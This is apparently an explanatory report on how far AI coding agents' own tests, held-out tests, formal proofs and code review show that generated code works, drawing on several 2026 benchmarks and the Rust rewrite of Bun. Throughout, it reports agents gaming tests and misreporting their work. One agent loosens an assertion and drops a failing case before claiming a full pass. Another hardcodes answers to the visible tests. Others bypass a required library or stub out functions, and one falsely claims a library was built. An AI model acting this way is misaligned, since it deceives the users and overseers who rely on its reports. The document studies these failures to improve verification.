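To measure how many faults a set of tests would catch, researchers need programs with known faults. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, built such a collection from 165 open-source command-line applications written in Rust, Go, C and C++. Each application has a working reference program and a large reference test suite, with a median of 679 tests. They prepared each one in five steps:

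1. A coding agent writes a specification that describes every behaviour the reference tests check.
2. For each section of the specification, the researchers select six reference tests. For each of these tests, an agent alters the working program so that it violates the behaviour the test checks.
3. The researchers keep the three best candidates per section, and an agent narrows their faults so that they affect as few other tests as possible.
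4. They discard a broken version if the intended test does not detect it, or if more than 20 percent of the unrelated tests do.
5. Agents write trial programs and tests from the specification, and the researchers have it corrected wherever it caused a failure. They stop when it accounts for fewer than five percent of the failures of the generated tests.

This leaves a median of 67 broken versions per application. The reference suite detects all of them, and exactly one reference test detects 73 percent of them. The coding agent under evaluation receives only the specification and writes a complete test suite from it. Two figures describe the result:

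validity rate = tests that pass on the reference program / all tests the agent wrote

mutation score = broken versions that at least one valid test detects / all broken versions

Invalid tests do not count towards the mutation score, because a test that fails on every program would otherwise "detect" every broken version. A suite can have a high validity rate and a low mutation score. For example, a suite that checks the late fee only at 10 and 60 days has a validity rate of 100 percent, but its mutation score is zero if the function with `>=` is the only broken version.

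The researchers also had the same models write whole programs from the specifications and ran the reference tests on them.

| Model | Mutation score | Validity rate | Reference tests passed by the model's own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
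| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

For a typical application with 67 broken versions, a mutation score of 55.5 percent means that Claude Opus 5's suite detects about 37 and misses about 30, which pass every valid test in the suite. A person who checked the tests one by one would find 96 percent of them correct and could easily conclude that the software was well tested.

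The models evidently understood the specifications, since their programs passed up to 93 percent of the reference tests, but they left many requirements untested. In one application, ast-grep, the `run` command searches code and should accept several paths. A broken version ignores every path after the first. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault by testing with two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested with only one and missed it.

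In other cases the agent tried the right input but checked too little of the output. The same application can generate setup scripts for different command-line shells, and one broken version produces the script for the wrong shell. Claude Opus 5 requested the affected script, but its test checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands, which was also true of the wrong one. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gives a more extreme example, where the benchmark replaced the whole body of a mail-handling function with an instruction to return 0. GPT-5.4 had tested the function on a mailbox of messages that the program had already processed. The correct result there was also 0, so the test still passed.

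Egashira and colleagues examined several possible remedies. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the reference program, its validity rate rose to 98.4 percent, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7 to 38.1 percent. More reasoning raised the score from 31.3 percent at the lowest setting to 46.5 percent at the highest one tested. Suite size probably matters too, because GPT-5.6 Sol's suites had about 80 percent fewer tests than the reference suites, while Claude Opus 5's had only nine percent fewer. Combining the suites of three models still left 41 percent of the broken versions undetected.

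The mutation score doesn't measure how many of its own mistakes an agent would catch. The researchers deliberately made the faults narrow, and agents may make cruder errors that are easier to detect. But few real projects have a specification as thorough as the researchers'. On 30 applications with extensive developer documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score was 25.5 percent with the researchers' specification and 4.0 percent with the documentation.

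### Tests that reject correct code

A validity rate based on one reference program can also make tests look better than they are, because a problem usually has several correct solutions. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect solutions to 619 software problems, using the official tests to decide which were correct. They then had agents write tests from the problem descriptions and ran those tests on all the solutions.

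GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6 percent of the incorrect solutions but accepted only 50.2 percent of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests were less strict, rejecting 85.9 percent of the incorrect solutions and accepting 66.8 percent of the correct ones. The best agent's tests classified every solution correctly for only 9.2 percent of the problems.

These results differ from the validity rates above 90 percent in TestSuiteBench partly because a single invalid test is enough to reject a correct solution. If each of 20 tests independently has a 96 percent chance of being valid, the chance that all 20 are valid is 0.96^20, or about 44 percent. Lu and colleagues also left out problems that were easy to reproduce with a test, and their agents worked from problem reports instead of detailed specifications.

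In one problem, the Caddy web server failed to start when its settings listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the original program and passed on the official repair, which is the usual standard for a good test. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted an incorrect solution. It also required an error when the list was empty, which nobody had asked for, so it rejected a correct solution.

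At these rates, a pass is better evidence that a solution is correct than a failure is that it is wrong. If half of all solutions are correct, a solution that passes GPT-5.6 Sol's tests is correct at least 81 percent of the time, since 0.502 / (0.502 + 0.114) = 0.81. Up to 36 percent of the solutions that do not pass are also correct. But these agents wrote their tests without access to the solutions, whereas an agent that tests its own work has usually just written the code.

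### When the test writer has seen the faulty code

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, gave 11 language models a task description together with either correct or incorrect code and asked for tests. When the code was correct, 73.9 percent of the tests were right, compared with 47.1 percent when it was incorrect. On 41 tasks from real projects, the tests detected 13.5 percent of the bugs when the models received the corrected code and 7.1 percent when they received the faulty code. The models were less easily misled by code they had written themselves. All the models are now old, and the smallest had only about seven billion parameters.

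*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) later found the same effect in 2025 models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. It used 318 functions with real bugs from Java projects and ran every test on both the faulty and the fixed versions. One function was supposed to compare two pieces of text by their contents, but the faulty version returned "not equal" when Java stored the same text in two different types of object. A model given the faulty version wrote a test that required this wrong answer.

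| What the model received | Tests that repeat the bug | Tests that catch the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Description that a model wrote from the faulty code | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| That description and the faulty code | 3.80% | 3.17% |

The percentages are low because more than half of the tests checked behaviour that was the same in both versions. On average, the models caught the bug in 45 of the 318 functions when given the faulty code, 73 when given the description instead, and 52 when given both. When given neither, they had to rely on the function's name, inputs and surroundings, and caught the bug in 55. The models that wrote the most bug-catching tests when given fixed code also tended to write the most tests that repeated the bug when given faulty code.

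*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a coding agent's normal work. Five models wrote tests for faulty solutions to short Python tasks. The tests caught about 14 percent of the faults when the faulty code was already in the conversation as the model's own answer, and 25 percent when the model wrote the tests in a new conversation from the task description alone. These rates are low partly because the researchers excluded faults that were easy to detect.

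Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their tests did not close the gap. When asked to verify its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 of them, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but caught fewer faults. Line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, did not explain the difference, as it was above 95 percent in both conditions for every model. Coverage measured on faulty code may not indicate whether the tests will detect the fault, according to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026). In the late-fee example, two assertions cover every line, and both match the mistaken behavior.

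Adding more tests does not reveal a mistaken assumption if all the tests depend on it. An agent that wrongly believes 30 days is late enough for a fee can add tests for 40, 50 and 90 days without discovering its error. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 programs that agents had written to judge other agents' solutions, each with a requirement that did not follow from the task. In eight cases, the agent had tested its program only with solutions that happened to meet that requirement. The benchmark's term for this is "confirmatory self-testing".

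### Tests that the agent cannot change

An agent that controls its own tests can also make them pass by changing them. In the case study *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent that was supposed to repair failing tests replaced an assertion that a value equals 5 with one that accepts any nonzero number. In another group of tests, it removed a case it could not get to pass, then reported a 100 percent pass rate for the rest.

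*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by using separate agents to write the test and the repair. The test agent receives the problem description and the original code, but not the repair. The harness accepts its test only if the test fails on the original code, as it should if it detects the reported problem. The harness then locks the test. The repair agent receives the test's output and can revise its code up to five times, but cannot edit the test. The harness submits the solution as soon as it passes the test.

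In one example from the Django project, the repair agent had written a check that skipped empty lists. The independent test failed because an empty list did not produce the required error. The agent corrected the condition, and the test passed. If the repair agent had written the test itself, it might have overlooked empty lists in the test too.

The benefit depends heavily on how good the tests are. Tao and colleagues kept the same repair agent, based on the small open model Qwen3.5-35B, and changed only where the tests came from.

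| Source of the tests | Problems solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| No separate tests | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B after training in test writing | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% |
| Tests from the benchmark itself | 69.4% |

The agent solved about 20 fewer of the 500 problems with the weak model's tests and about 20 more with the strong model's. The weak model, Qwen3.5-35B, wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed on the official repair for 22.2 percent of the problems. The strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so for 87.8 percent. A test that fails on the official repair can lead an agent away from a correct solution, and in this system the agent can't correct the test. It can only submit its code despite the failure.

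Strong models can also benefit from tests written by a separate agent running the same model. When GPT-5.6 wrote both the code and the tests, the share of solved problems rose from 81.5 to 85.7 percent. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the share rose only from 61.6 to 62.3 percent, although the benchmark's own tests would have raised it to 73.4 percent. SWE-bench Pro problems typically involve more separate behaviours, and the test agent concentrates on one. Part of each gain may also come from the extra attempts, since the agent without separate tests did not get the same amount of computation.

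Separate agents can still make the same mistake. Tao and colleagues note that both read the same problem description and may misinterpret it in the same way.

### When self-tests catch errors

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current agents on 73 tasks. In each task, the agent develops one software feature in two to ten stages, extending its own code from one stage to the next. The researchers check each stage with held-out tests but don't tell the agent the result. Across all ten agents, 62.7 percent of first stages passed, but only 28.5 percent of the features worked as a whole at the end.

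Errors inherited from earlier stages were a common cause of failure, present in 72.9 percent of the later stages that failed. The agent got the new behaviour right in 70.2 percent of stages that followed a pass on the held-out tests, but in only 22.6 percent of those that followed a failure. In 94.9 percent of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error, and its tests rarely rechecked earlier stages. The strongest agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6 percent of first stages but completed only 49.3 percent of the features.

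An agent's own tests work best when it knows what the result should be but makes a mistake in producing it. In the payment run, the expected count came from the bank's file rather than the new code, so the test could reveal the duplicates. When the agent later assumed that payments with the same date, payer and amount were always the same payment, any expected value it derived from that assumption would have matched the faulty result.

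A person can check how strong the tests are by breaking the code on purpose and seeing whether any test fails. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends this especially when one agent has written both the code and the tests, and points to existing tools that automate it. A change that no test catches doesn't always mean the tests are weak, since some changes leave the program's behaviour the same.

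Deliberately breaking the code reveals weak tests but not wrong ones. Changing `>=` to `>` in the late-fee function makes the agent's test fail. The test therefore looks strong, but it is wrong, because the change corrects the function. Finding a wrong test requires comparing its expected values with a source other than the agent's code. A fresh test agent can do this if the request contains the answer, as it did with "more than 30 days". It cannot do this for the identical invoices in the payment import, because only the accountant knew about them. The missing test would check that two payments for such invoices in the bank file produce two payments in the database.

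## What does it prove when the code passes tests the agent did not write?

When someone other than the agent writes a test, the expected results do not depend on the agent's misunderstandings. If the employee who asked for the late fee had also written a test, it would have required no fee after exactly 30 days, and the agent's function would have failed. Passing such a test is stronger evidence than passing one of the agent's own, but only for the cases the test contains. The payment import passed 41 tests that the agent had not written and still lost payments, because none of the tests included two identical payments.

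It also matters whether the agent could use the tests while it worked. An agent runs visible tests, reads which ones fail and revises its code until they pass. It may do this by building what the user asked for, or by fixing each failure so narrowly that little else works. Held-out tests help to distinguish these cases because the agent cannot see them while it works, so it cannot fit its code to them. If a company reports the failures to the agent and lets it try again, the tests are no longer held out.

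### How far visible tests overstate the result

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between passing visible tests and passing held-out ones on 30 tasks. Each task asks an agent to build a whole program from a written specification. The programs range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives an average of 59 visible tests, which check the program's features one at a time. An average of 93 held-out tests check the same features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test may do all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so a correct program passes both sets.

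The measure is a simple subtraction:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs did much worse on the held-out ones. For Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between the two scores averaged 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Large gaps were more common in large programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size alone predicted the gap poorly (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points in programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points in those over 25,000 lines.

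Most of the failures Zhao and colleagues inspected were unintentional. In a typical case, one agent wrote separate code for each database feature, and each piece passed its own tests, but the grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. The database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out tests.

A few agents did game the tests. One delivered a "compiler" that contained stored answers to the visible tests and compiled nothing. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The program managing the run kept whichever version had the highest visible score, so it discarded the real compiler, and a person who knew only those scores would have done the same.

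The researchers call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. That label is too broad, since combining features is also harder than building them separately. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible set, the gap for one database fell from 35 points to nine, so the agent had apparently lacked only the information in those tests. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed for several other programs. The gap also has to be read alongside the held-out score, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

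Even a large, respected test suite can omit a whole kind of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in an earlier project. The compiler had already passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs that developers use to test real compilers. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the 299 held-out ones. Nearly all the failures came from 61 tests containing invalid programs, which a C compiler is supposed to reject. For instance, the compiler accepted a program that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard suite had checked only that valid programs run correctly.

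### Passing every test without delivering the request

A program can also pass all its tests while lacking what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub Copilot's command-line agent to rebuild an interactive data table using Angular instead of React, both toolkits for building web pages. They told it to write a reusable library, meaning code that other programmers can build into their own applications. The original program served as the specification, so the agent could run it to answer any question about the table's behaviour.

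The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a browser and compare its behaviour with the original's. They ran the agent 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5, under three conditions. In six runs the agent had no access to the tests. In another six it could run them and see the names of those that failed, but could not read their code, and its instructions included a warning to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal. The last six runs were similar but without the warning.

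A table does nothing until an application displays it, so the tests needed a small demo application that used the library. The researchers therefore checked whether the demo really used the library. They examined four functions of the table: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving between cells with the keyboard.

| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library |
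|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
| Yes, with the warning | 6 | 221–222 in five runs, 161 in one | 2 |
| Yes, without the warning | 6 | 221–222 | 5 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. Their own tests did not reveal the 33 to 74 behaviours that were missing or wrong. With the tests, 11 of 12 runs passed at least 221, and in the twelfth the agent never ran them. But in seven of those 11 runs, the agent had written at least one of the four functions directly into the demo. Across the 11 runs, this happened with 20 of 44 functions. For 12 of these 20, the library contained a version the demo never used, and for the other eight it contained no working version.

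To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed, so passing them did not depend on the library. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

The agents' reports on their work did not reveal the problem. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had implemented the table and that all 222 tests passed, but it had put everything in a single application file of 1,758 lines and delivered no library. Access to the researchers' tests also seems to have discouraged another good practice, writing one's own tests. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without access, and none in the six runs with access.

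The result comes from one task and one product with two models, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is. The demo was also an unusual weak point, because the agent wrote both the library and the only program that used it. The six runs without access to the tests delivered no demo, and the researchers wrote their own application around each of those libraries. A company can do the same and run its tests through an application that the agent cannot edit.

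### Wrong patches that passed a benchmark

SWE-bench uses tests that human developers wrote. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark runs two sets of these tests after the agent has finished. The first contains tests that failed because of the reported problem and should now pass, and the second contains tests that passed before and should still pass.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed that these tests had accepted many wrong patches (proposed changes to the code). They had GPT-4o write additional tests and ran them on both the agents' patches and the official human-written fixes. When an agent's patch and the official fix gave different results, two of the researchers examined the patch and the test. The team also corrected faults in the program that reads the test results. They found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct, 176 in a smaller version called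 SWE-bench Lite and 169 in SWE-bench Verified.

One problem required seaborn, a program for drawing charts, to fit a curve to pairs of x and y values even when some values were missing. The official test covered only data with missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from the x and y lists separately and then required the lists to have the same length. When only x had a missing value, the lists had different lengths and the program stopped with an error.

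The extra tests found weaknesses in 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. On those 26, agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the official tests, and 92 of them (15.7 percent) were wrong. The corrections affected 24.4 percent of the entries on the public ranking. These counts are minimums because GPT-4o's tests can also miss faults.

A pass can also conceal how the agent reached it. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 successful runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified problems. For each run, it built a map of the routes taken in other successful runs on the same problem. It then scored the run on how well it matched the map and on whether it moved sensibly from exploring the code to changing and checking it. It classed the 122 runs (10.7 percent) that scored below a fixed threshold as "lucky" passes.

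| Type of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated, poorly directed attempts until one passed | 42 |
| A partial repair that passed because of gaps in the tests | 41 |
| A short run with no checking | 19 |
| A valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| A very long, unfocused search | 5 |

The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2 percent for GPT-4.1. It was 18.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, so a newer model did not necessarily work more soundly.

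A lucky pass can still be correct, because trial and error can end in working code, and Sahoo and colleagues classify 15 of the 122 lucky passes as valid alternatives. The 41 partial repairs, 3.6 percent of all passes, are the most relevant to whether the code works. But a program assigned these categories from patterns in the traces, and the researchers did not confirm each one by testing the patch further. The score is therefore more useful for deciding which passing runs a person should examine first than for judging whether a patch is correct.

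The maintainers who decide which changes enter an open-source project apply a broader standard than any test suite. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would have an adjusted rate of 50 percent.

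Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed. They rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, though the code may have given correct results. Others broke other parts of the program or did not solve the reported problem, despite passing every official test. The tests seemed to reject valid patches less often. When the maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

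The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models may do better. METR also stresses that each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the patch after a review. The maintainers worked without their projects' usual automated checks and knew that the patches had passed tests.

One response has been to make the maintainers' standard part of the benchmark. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published FrontierCode in June 2026. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours preparing its tasks. They also listed what they would require before merging a solution, including correct behaviour and no damage to existing functions.

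### An old program as the test oracle

Independent tests are most convincing when a new program only has to behave the same way as an existing one. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the largest well-documented case. Bun, which runs and packages JavaScript code, contained 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust because Rust's compiler prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once. They finished in 11 days, and the final change added about a million lines.

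The old program served as a test oracle in two ways. First, Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and run Bun from the outside, so they worked on both versions without changes. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Second, the agents translated each of the 1,448 Zig files into a corresponding Rust file, so a reviewer could compare the two. For every change, at least two other copies of Claude, which had not written the code, looked for reasons it might be wrong.

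The agents could see the test suite and kept revising the code until every test passed, which carried the same risk as in SpecBench. Early on, for example, Sumner asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile. Some replaced functions that did not compile with empty stand-ins, which satisfied the request but left the functions missing. He stopped this by changing the reviewing agents' instructions.

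Sumner could not have read everything. A million lines in 11 days is more than 3,800 an hour, day and night. Instead, he divided his attention:

- He spent about three hours working out the translation rules with Claude before the agents wrote any code, and read through the resulting guides.
- He watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days. When he found a fault, he usually changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.
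- He checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the old and new code, and read much of the code side by side himself.
- Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running. No test had been skipped or deleted. He also tried a number of commands by hand.

The new version passed the whole test suite on Linux, macOS and Windows, and Sumner merged it on May 14, 2026. By July 8, people had found 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and no longer did. The Bun team has fixed all of them, and Sumner describes four.

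| What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|
| Live reloading failed in some web projects | In Zig, a step inside an assertion always ran. Rust removes that kind of assertion from release builds, and the step disappeared with it. |
| Reading certain text crashed the program | The old code ignored a stray last byte, but its Rust replacement stopped with an error. |
| Some large projects crashed | An agent had left a placeholder value of 64 in the code, which lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. |
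| A package name appeared with an extra letter | The new code looked for colour markers in the finished text, including the name, and misread one. |

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Reading the files side by side was practical because they looked alike, but for the same reason it was a poor way to find them. The placeholder went undetected through more than 60,000 tests, apparently because none used enough file names to reach the limit.

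Nineteen regressions is a small number for a program of this size, but it includes only the faults people had noticed in less than eight weeks. Bun had not yet published the Rust version as a regular release, but it was already in wide use because Claude Code had included it since June 17. Willison (2026) found supporting evidence for this in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained the number of a Bun version that was not yet public. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and most of what is known about the project comes from his account.

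The team has since looked for faults that the tests could not reveal. It has completed 11 rounds of AI security review and runs a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of unusual inputs, on every part of Bun that reads files or code. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzer had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

A test that requires the new version to match the old one would also accept the old program's mistakes. The agents copied an error from the Zig code that could make the program write just past the end of a list, and the lower limit on file names made it possible for real projects to trigger it.

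### When there is nothing to compare with

The payment import falls between a translation and new software. The old version handled a first import correctly but went wrong when someone imported a file twice, so it can serve as a reference only for first imports. The company could run both versions on the past year's bank files, importing each file once into an empty test database, and compare the results. If the files contained two identical payments without references, the old version would record both and the new one only one. The comparison would expose the fault even if nobody had thought of identical invoices. Someone would still have to decide which version was right, but the accountant could do that quickly from a concrete example.

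Entirely new software has no earlier version to compare against, so people have to supply the expected results from worked examples, an official standard, or records of how employees did the job by hand. Each source covers only certain cases. The benchmarks in this section avoid the problem by starting from a program that already works. *SpecBench* has a reference program for every task, and *Building to the Test* used the original table. A company that asks an agent for something new usually has neither, so its independent tests will probably be weaker than these studies suggest.

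### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Tests can check only some of the inputs a program might receive. Bun's fuzzer made 100 billion runs, but there are about 1.1 trillion different five-byte inputs. Formal verification can cover every possible input by stating a property of the program exactly and proving mathematically that the program always has it.

For the late fee, the specification could be:

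for every whole number d ≥ 0, late_fee(d) = 5 if d > 30, and 0 otherwise.

A proof checker is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. It would reject every attempted proof that the agent's function meets this specification, because the function charges five euros when d is 30. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an excellent use of language models, because the checker rejects any invalid step a model invents and the model has to try again. The checker is a small, verified program, so a person can rely on an accepted proof without reading it or trusting the model that wrote it.

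Until recently, formal verification took too much expert work for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, required 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Smith's title puts the proofs at 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts them at a billion. Either length is too much for a person to read, but a proof checker makes reading the proofs unnecessary.

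The proofs build on small test programs that pass an input to a library. A fuzzer runs such a program on many inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude instead proved, for example, that the program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Attackers often use memory errors to take control of a computer. A program that has such an error cannot be proved free of it, so the work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Claude sometimes had to repair the library before it could complete the proof.

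Each part of that statement sets a limit. A proof of this kind covers:

- memory errors, not whether the library's answers are right
- inputs up to the chosen size, not larger ones
- the parts of the library that the test program uses
- a program that does one thing at a time, not several in parallel
- the version compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor

The last limit has an advantage. A compiler can introduce faults when it translates source code into instructions for a processor, but Claude proved properties of the compiled instructions, so the result does not depend on the compiler being correct. However, a library compiled for another processor has different instructions and needs its own proof. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 processors are far more common than RISC-V and harder to describe mathematically. His team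 has published what it believes is the first proof covering a complete program running on Linux on an x86 processor.

Other projects prove properties of a model of the software, a simplified mathematical description of it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of Anthropic's software packages in this way. The work led to 16 pull requests that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but argue that it does not show whether the code is correct, because the proof applies to the model and someone has to establish that the model matches the code. Their logical point holds even though they work for a company that sells verification and so have an interest in stressing how much expertise remains necessary.

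As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove. An agent that misunderstood the late fee could write d ≥ 30 in both the specification and the code. The checker would then accept a proof that the code meets the specification, even though both are wrong. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, observes that verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean many different things by "verified".

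The payment import shows how easily a reasonable specification can miss the point. Let D be the database and F a bank file. The employee's request to make the import safe to run twice translates naturally into:

import(import(D, F), F) = import(D, F).

The property is that importing a file a second time changes nothing. The faulty import has this property, and an agent could prove that it does, but an import that ignores every payment has it too. To exclude both, the company would need a second property, that the first import of a file adds exactly one payment for each row. A person can read these two properties in a minute, however long the code and the proof are. But the second is right only if two identical rows always represent two payments, rather than one payment that the bank listed twice. The proof checker cannot determine whether that is true, though the accountant may know.

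## Can people still review and understand the finished code?

Tests and proofs cover only requirements that someone has written down. Code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it enters the project, can catch faults they miss because the reader may notice an unwritten requirement. In the payment import, a reviewer who knew about the customers with identical invoices could see from the diff that the rule for matching payments was wrong. But reviewers need enough time to read the change and enough knowledge of the software to judge it, and coding agents make both harder to come by.

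### What a diff leaves out

A careful reader of a diff may find a wrong comparison or a test that the agent has weakened.

Many of an agent's actions don't appear in the diff. If the agent deleted rows from a live database or sent the customer list to an outside server, the diff would look the same, and the reviewer would need the agent's trace or the system's logs to find out.

Missing behaviour is hard to spot because the diff contains only what the agent wrote. If an import should also handle refunds but the agent left them out, no line in the diff will mention refunds, so the reviewer has to think of them unprompted.

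A change can also be correct where the agent made it but break something in a file outside the diff. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One developer described an AI-written fix for a problem in a mail program that broke the way everyone views mail "99% of the time", which the team realised only after merging it.

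Reviewers used to fill such gaps by asking the author. In the survey, 49 percent of developers said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change than before AI-assisted coding, and 26 percent said this happened less often. One interviewee said that reviewers used to read less closely when they knew the author's code usually worked, but that every pull request now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's.

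### How long it takes to read the code

*A practical guide to risk-based code review*, a page by the vendor Cortex, describes a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found far fewer defects once a session went beyond 200 to 400 lines, or when they reviewed more than roughly 500 lines per hour. The hourly figure is widely cited, but it dates from before coding agents.

A realistic volume of code comes from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, who studied a mid-sized software company. In April 2026, its active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each, and the median size was 61 lines. If every pull request had that size, reading one developer's output for the month would take

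44.3 × 61 / 500 = 5.4 hours.

Some organisations produce far more. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. The table again assumes 61 lines per change.

| Code to read | Lines | Time at 500 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's month at the mid-sized company, early 2025 | 742 | 1.5 hours |
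| One developer's month at the same company, April 2026 | 2,702 | 5.4 hours |
| The Rust version of Bun | About 1 million | 2,000 hours |
| One day's changes at Anthropic, May 2026 | 152,500 | 305 hours |
| One day's changes at Anthropic, September 2026 | 1.83 million | 3,660 hours |

At September's rate, Anthropic would need about 460 people reading code eight hours a day, though by the Cisco figures their attention would fade after 48 minutes.

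The mid-sized company's volume looks manageable by comparison, but the estimate is probably too low because a few very large pull requests can pull the average far above the median. If the average were five times the median, reading one developer's pull requests for a month would take 27 hours. The estimate also leaves out the time a reviewer spends working out what a change is for, trying it and discussing it. Developers often complained about large changes in the survey by Newman and colleagues, where 60 percent said such changes had become more frequent and 13 percent said less frequent.

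### What happened when a company doubled its output

The study by He and colleagues covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 at the end of the study period.

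AI use may not explain the whole increase. The researchers compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with colleagues' output in the same months. They estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5 at the usage levels of April 2026. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, so its cause is unclear.

The total number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

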